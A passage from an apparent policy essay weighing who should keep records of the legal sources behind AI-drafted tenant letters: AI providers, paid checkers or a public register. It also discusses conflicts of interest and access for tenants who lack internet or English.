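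The person who sends the letter may be responsible too. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that liability can arise when someone adopts a chatbot's false statement as their own. A letting agent who sent a tenant an AI-drafted letter with a wrong record of its sources could not simply blame the chatbot.

### Whose interests each arrangement serves

An AI provider that maintained the record would be checking its own letters, and it would benefit commercially from reporting that they passed. It could also stop the service at any time, as Google did with the ClaimReview display.

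Checkers have an interest in pleasing whoever pays them. A landlord's agent with hundreds of properties is a better customer than a tenant with one deposit claim, and a checker who often reported problems might lose the agent's business. Random audits by the certifying body would help, but someone would have to fund them.

Private record-keepers may also depend on the government for data. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*, Leahy, the founder of a small company, describes an archive of court information that more than 1,500 journalists used. Leahy says the government delayed a licence for over a year, then argued that the company had no rights without one. The company announced that it would delete the archive, then decided not to. This is one side of the dispute, but it shows how quickly a private archive can come under threat.

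A public register would not have to please customers, but government could have an interest in its contents, since ministers decide housing policy and councils are landlords. The register would need editors whom neither ministers nor councils could overrule on a point of law. It would also need long-term funding to keep its entries current, because an out-of-date official entry could mislead more people than a single bad letter.

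A public register seems the best place to record the law, because each check would serve thousands of letters and both sides could read the same entry. Providers could copy its entries into their drafts, and advisers could concentrate on whether the law applies to the tenant's facts. Each organisation would then do work close to what it does now.

### Tenants who cannot use the system

Some tenants have no reliable internet access, do not read English well or write their letters by hand. With a public register, an adviser or librarian could look up an entry for them. In a market, a tenant who couldn't pay would have no record unless a charity helped. If providers made the records, a tenant who used a free chatbot that didn't make them would also have no record, even if every claim in the letter was correct.

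The landlord also needs access to the record. If reading it required an account with the tenant's AI provider, a landlord who refused to sign up could not read it.

These tenants would be worst off if landlords and courts treated a missing record as a sign that a letter is unreliable. A handwritten letter that correctly cites section 213 deserves the same answer as one with a signed record, and any scheme should tell recipients this.
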